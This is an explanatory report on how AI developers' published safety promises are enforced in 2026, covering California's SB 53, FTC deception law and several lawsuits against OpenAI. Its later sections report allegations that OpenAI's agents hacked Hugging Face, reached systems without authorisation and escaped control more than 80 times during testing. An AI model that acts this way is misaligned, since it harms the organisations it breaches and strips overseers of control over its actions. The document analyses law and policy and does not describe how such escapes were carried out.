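A $1 million fine is only 0.002% of annual sales for a company that sells $50 billion a year, while the EU's AI Act allows fines of up to 3%. If each week of delay costs the company $10 million, skipping a two-week test saves it $20 million, so a single fine would not deter it even if it were certain to be caught. The total fine could be higher, because the law does not define how to count violations.

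A company can also avoid a breach by changing its framework. The law sets no minimum for the thresholds or safeguards, and a developer that weakens them only has to publish the new version and explain why.

### Broken promises as deception

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer-protection agency, can act against "unfair or deceptive" business practices. Under a policy it adopted in 1983, a practice is deceptive if it meets three conditions:

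1. The company said, left out or did something likely to mislead consumers.
2. A consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances would be misled.
3. The point is *material*, meaning that it is likely to affect what consumers do, such as whether they buy the product.

The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone. It usually can't fine a company for a first offence of this kind, but it can obtain an order and seek penalties if the company breaks it. Facebook, for example, accepted an order in 2012 over broken privacy promises and agreed in 2019 to pay $5 billion for violating it.

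The Cato Institute argues that the FTC could punish signatories of the 2026 White House accord in the same way, because they made their promises publicly. The argument is most plausible for specific statements. If a company announced that an outside auditor had approved its controls but had never hired one, a bank that chose the company's model for that reason would have been misled about something material.

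Other breaches would be harder to pursue. The promise of "robust" controls is so vague that the FTC would struggle to prove it false, and most chatbot users have probably never heard of the accord. A company might also have meant to keep its promise and failed. The Cato Institute asks whether the government would wait for a ruling or settlement before imposing sanctions.

The FTC also chooses its own cases. The privacy group EPIC (2024) asked it to act against OpenAI two years before the accord, but a complaint can't compel it to act. Duball noted that Trump left the FTC out when he listed the agencies that would deal with wrongdoing. Days later, however, the FTC's chairman joined the leadership of Trump's AI task force. The FTC has confirmed that it is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over possible harm to consumers, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI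 Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). Nothing so far connects that investigation to the accord.

Deception law could discourage companies from signing an accord, because only signatories can be accused of breaking it. The more seriously companies take the FTC, the more reason they have to stay out or insist on vague wording. SB 53 does not discourage signing in this way, because it applies to every large developer whether or not it has signed.

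California may also have clarified what the accord's promise of an audit means. In September 2026 it became the first state to pass a law on audit standards, according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* SB 53 requires a developer only to describe how it uses outside evaluators, and the accord lets each company choose its auditor. If the new standards come to define what counts as an AI audit, a company whose audit falls far below them will find it harder to claim that it kept its promise.

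### The same sentence as a promise and as an aim

Suppose a large developer is choosing between two sentences for its framework:

> We will have an outside laboratory test every new model for its ability to carry out cyberattacks before we release it.

> We aim to have an outside laboratory test every new model for its ability to carry out cyberattacks before we release it.

It then releases a model that no laboratory has tested.

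| What happened | "We will" | "We aim to" |
|---|---|---|
| The company asked three laboratories, but none was free in time | Breach of SB 53 | Probably no breach |
| The company never contacted a laboratory and had no budget for one | Breach of SB 53, and possibly deception | Possibly a false statement, because it had no such aim |
| The company reported that a laboratory had tested the model | Breach of SB 53 and a false statement | A false statement |

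A company that says it "aims" to run a test is protected if it tries and fails. It has much less protection if it never tries, and none if it lies about the result. However, proving that the company never had that aim would take internal emails or a witness, while anyone could prove a breach of a firm promise to test by showing that the test did not happen.

The fine alone gives a company little reason to prefer the weaker wording. If it expected to miss the test for one model in five, and paid the full $1 million each time, writing "aim" would save it an average of $200,000 per model. Legal costs and bad publicity would probably worry it more.

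In December 2026, the accord's signatories set a firm date for the auditor but said only that they "will aim" for the board review. This came 17 days after California sued OpenAI, partly over its safety assurances. The timing suggests that the lawsuit may have led to the softer wording, but the companies may simply have been unsure when their boards could meet.

### Whether developers now promise less

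If SB 53 makes developers cautious about making promises, their frameworks should have become weaker after it passed. There is some evidence that developers have become cautious, but more about which document they put a promise in than about how much they promise.

Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, less than two weeks before SB 53 took effect. It said that this document would serve as its framework under the law, while its older Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary and might go beyond what the law required. Anthropic could therefore breach the older policy without breaching the framework that the law requires it to follow. However, SB 53 also bans false statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, whichever document they appear in.

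A company that splits its commitments between an enforceable document and a voluntary one can reduce its liability and still make ambitious promises in the latter. If it had to put everything into one enforceable text, it might delete the promises it was least sure of keeping. The North Sea governments similarly put their boldest targets into political declarations.

In February 2026, soon after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause unilaterally. The law gave it little reason to do so, because it had already designated a different document for compliance. Anthropic attributed the change to competition.

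Developers dropped some thresholds before SB 53 became law. OpenAI stopped treating persuasion as one of its main risk categories in April 2025, five months before Newsom signed the bill. Google DeepMind, by contrast, added a threshold for harmful manipulation that September. Companies were revising their frameworks often enough that we would expect some changes in 2026 even without SB 53.

OpenAI has also responded to a legal complaint by interpreting its framework narrowly. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in February 2026 the company called a passage on safeguards "ambiguous" and said the requirement applied to fewer models than critics thought. The passage predates the law, SB 53, so OpenAI can't have made it ambiguous to escape a penalty. But now that a penalty exists, OpenAI has a stronger reason to defend the narrow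 reading than to admit a mistake.

Comparing developers just above and just below $500 million in revenue would better test the law's effect, since only the larger ones must follow a framework. But few companies train such expensive models, and fewer still have revenue near $500 million.

### Whether the law protects careful companies

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed, arguing that without such a law, competition could push developers to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes. A legal minimum would let a careful company keep its programme with less of a disadvantage against a rival that had none.

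Whether this works depends on how the careful developer behaved before the law. Suppose each week of testing costs a developer $10 million in lost sales. If the careful developer promises four weeks and always does them, while its rival does none, the careful developer is $40 million worse off per model. If the law then makes the rival publish a framework, and the rival promises one week, the gap falls to $30 million.

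Now suppose that the first developer promised four weeks of testing but averaged only two, because it cut tests short whenever a launch was urgent. Its disadvantage was $20 million. If the law makes it test for all four weeks, its disadvantage rises to $30 million. It can reduce this to $10 million by promising two weeks instead. Its framework would look much weaker, although it would test as much as before.

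The protection is also limited because a rival can write an undemanding framework. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Nolan that SB 53 sets a low floor because a company can adopt any plan it likes and change it as needed.

Other developers were less enthusiastic about state rules. TechCrunch reported that OpenAI argued in a letter to Newsom, before he signed SB 53, that companies meeting federal or European standards should count as complying with California's. SB 53 allows something similar only for incident reports, and only for federal rules the state has approved.

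xAI went to court over a different California law, which requires developers to summarise their training data. A judge refused to suspend that law, and xAI appealed, according to S.T.O.P.'s *xAI LLC v. Bonta* (2026). xAI argues that the requirement violates its right to free speech. If it wins on broad grounds, companies could challenge SB 53's publication duties in a similar way.

### Complaints and lawsuits in 2026

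Four cases against OpenAI show how differently the law can treat a safety promise.

| Case | Main legal basis | Does it rest on a broken promise? | What the accuser can get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midas Project, February | SB 53 | Yes | Nothing directly, because it cannot sue |
| Florida, June | Deceptive practices, negligence and other grounds | Partly | Damages, court orders and up to $10,000 per violation |
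| Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, September | Hacking law | No | A court order, but no damages |
| California, November | Unfair competition and public nuisance | Partly | Court orders, profits and $2,500 per violation |

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the company's first model to reach the "high" level of cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project said that OpenAI's own framework therefore required extra safeguards against the model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI did not appear to have them in place.

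OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work independently for long periods, and that its tests and experts had found this one couldn't. But it acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure that ability. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, did not find the wording ambiguous. He is not neutral, since Encode was one of SB 53's sponsors, according to the California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models*.

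A court could settle the question, whereas no court could rule on critics' accusations that companies had broken the Seoul pledge. But the Attorney General would have to sue first, and his office would not tell Nolan whether it was investigating.

Florida's attorney general accuses OpenAI of hiding ChatGPT's risks and deceiving the public about them (Florida Attorney General, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*). The suit has ten counts, including fraudulent misrepresentation (PPC Land, 2026). Some counts concern what OpenAI told people, but negligence and strict liability would apply even if it had promised nothing. In September Florida also asked for a temporary order to stop OpenAI from developing models without independent oversight.

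On 29 September, the day of the White House accord, the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI over its agents' attack on Hugging Face. LASST is suing over its own losses, although Duball called the case a class action. Bot Mutiny reports that LASST says its staff spent dozens of hours briefing regulators and others on the attack, and that it considers this time enough of an injury to sue under California's Unfair Competition Law.

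LASST accuses OpenAI of breaking California's anti-hacking law, which would apply even if OpenAI had never published anything about safety. Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* that a separate California law bars a company from arguing in its defense that its AI caused the harm autonomously. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". LASST's founder said he acted after Hugging Face indicated that it would not sue and Nvidia agreed to buy the company, according to California Political Review's *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law* (2026).

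California's suit of 16 November accuses OpenAI of breaking a promise and breaching other duties. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, but broke its own internal policies and ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

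California's first claim against OpenAI, under the Unfair Competition Law, covers both the alleged misleading assurances and the alleged unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. The second claim is that unsafe testing is a public nuisance because it endangers the community. The complaint's title page cites the laws behind these two claims but not SB 53.

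One reason may be that the older laws are broader. SB 53 bans false statements about catastrophic risk, so it might not cover an assurance about ordinary security. The Unfair Competition Law has no such limit. Its penalties can also be much larger than they look. If a court counted a million misled customers as a million violations, penalties of $2,500 each would total $2.5 billion per defendant.

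California can also hold OpenAI to its commitments more directly. When Attorney General Rob Bonta cleared the company's restructuring in 2025, he signed a binding agreement that required an internal committee to review the safety of each model, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). OpenAI wanted his approval, so he had more leverage than the public has when a company publishes a pledge.

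OpenAI says the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has found, and that it has since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The state complains that OpenAI still hasn't answered its detailed questions about the incidents, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). No court has yet ruled on either claim.

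The grounds on which California wins or loses could affect what developers promise in future. If it won only because assurances were misleading, developers would have a reason to say less about how they test their models. Winning on unauthorised access or public nuisance would not give them that reason, because a company would be liable on those grounds even if it had promised nothing.
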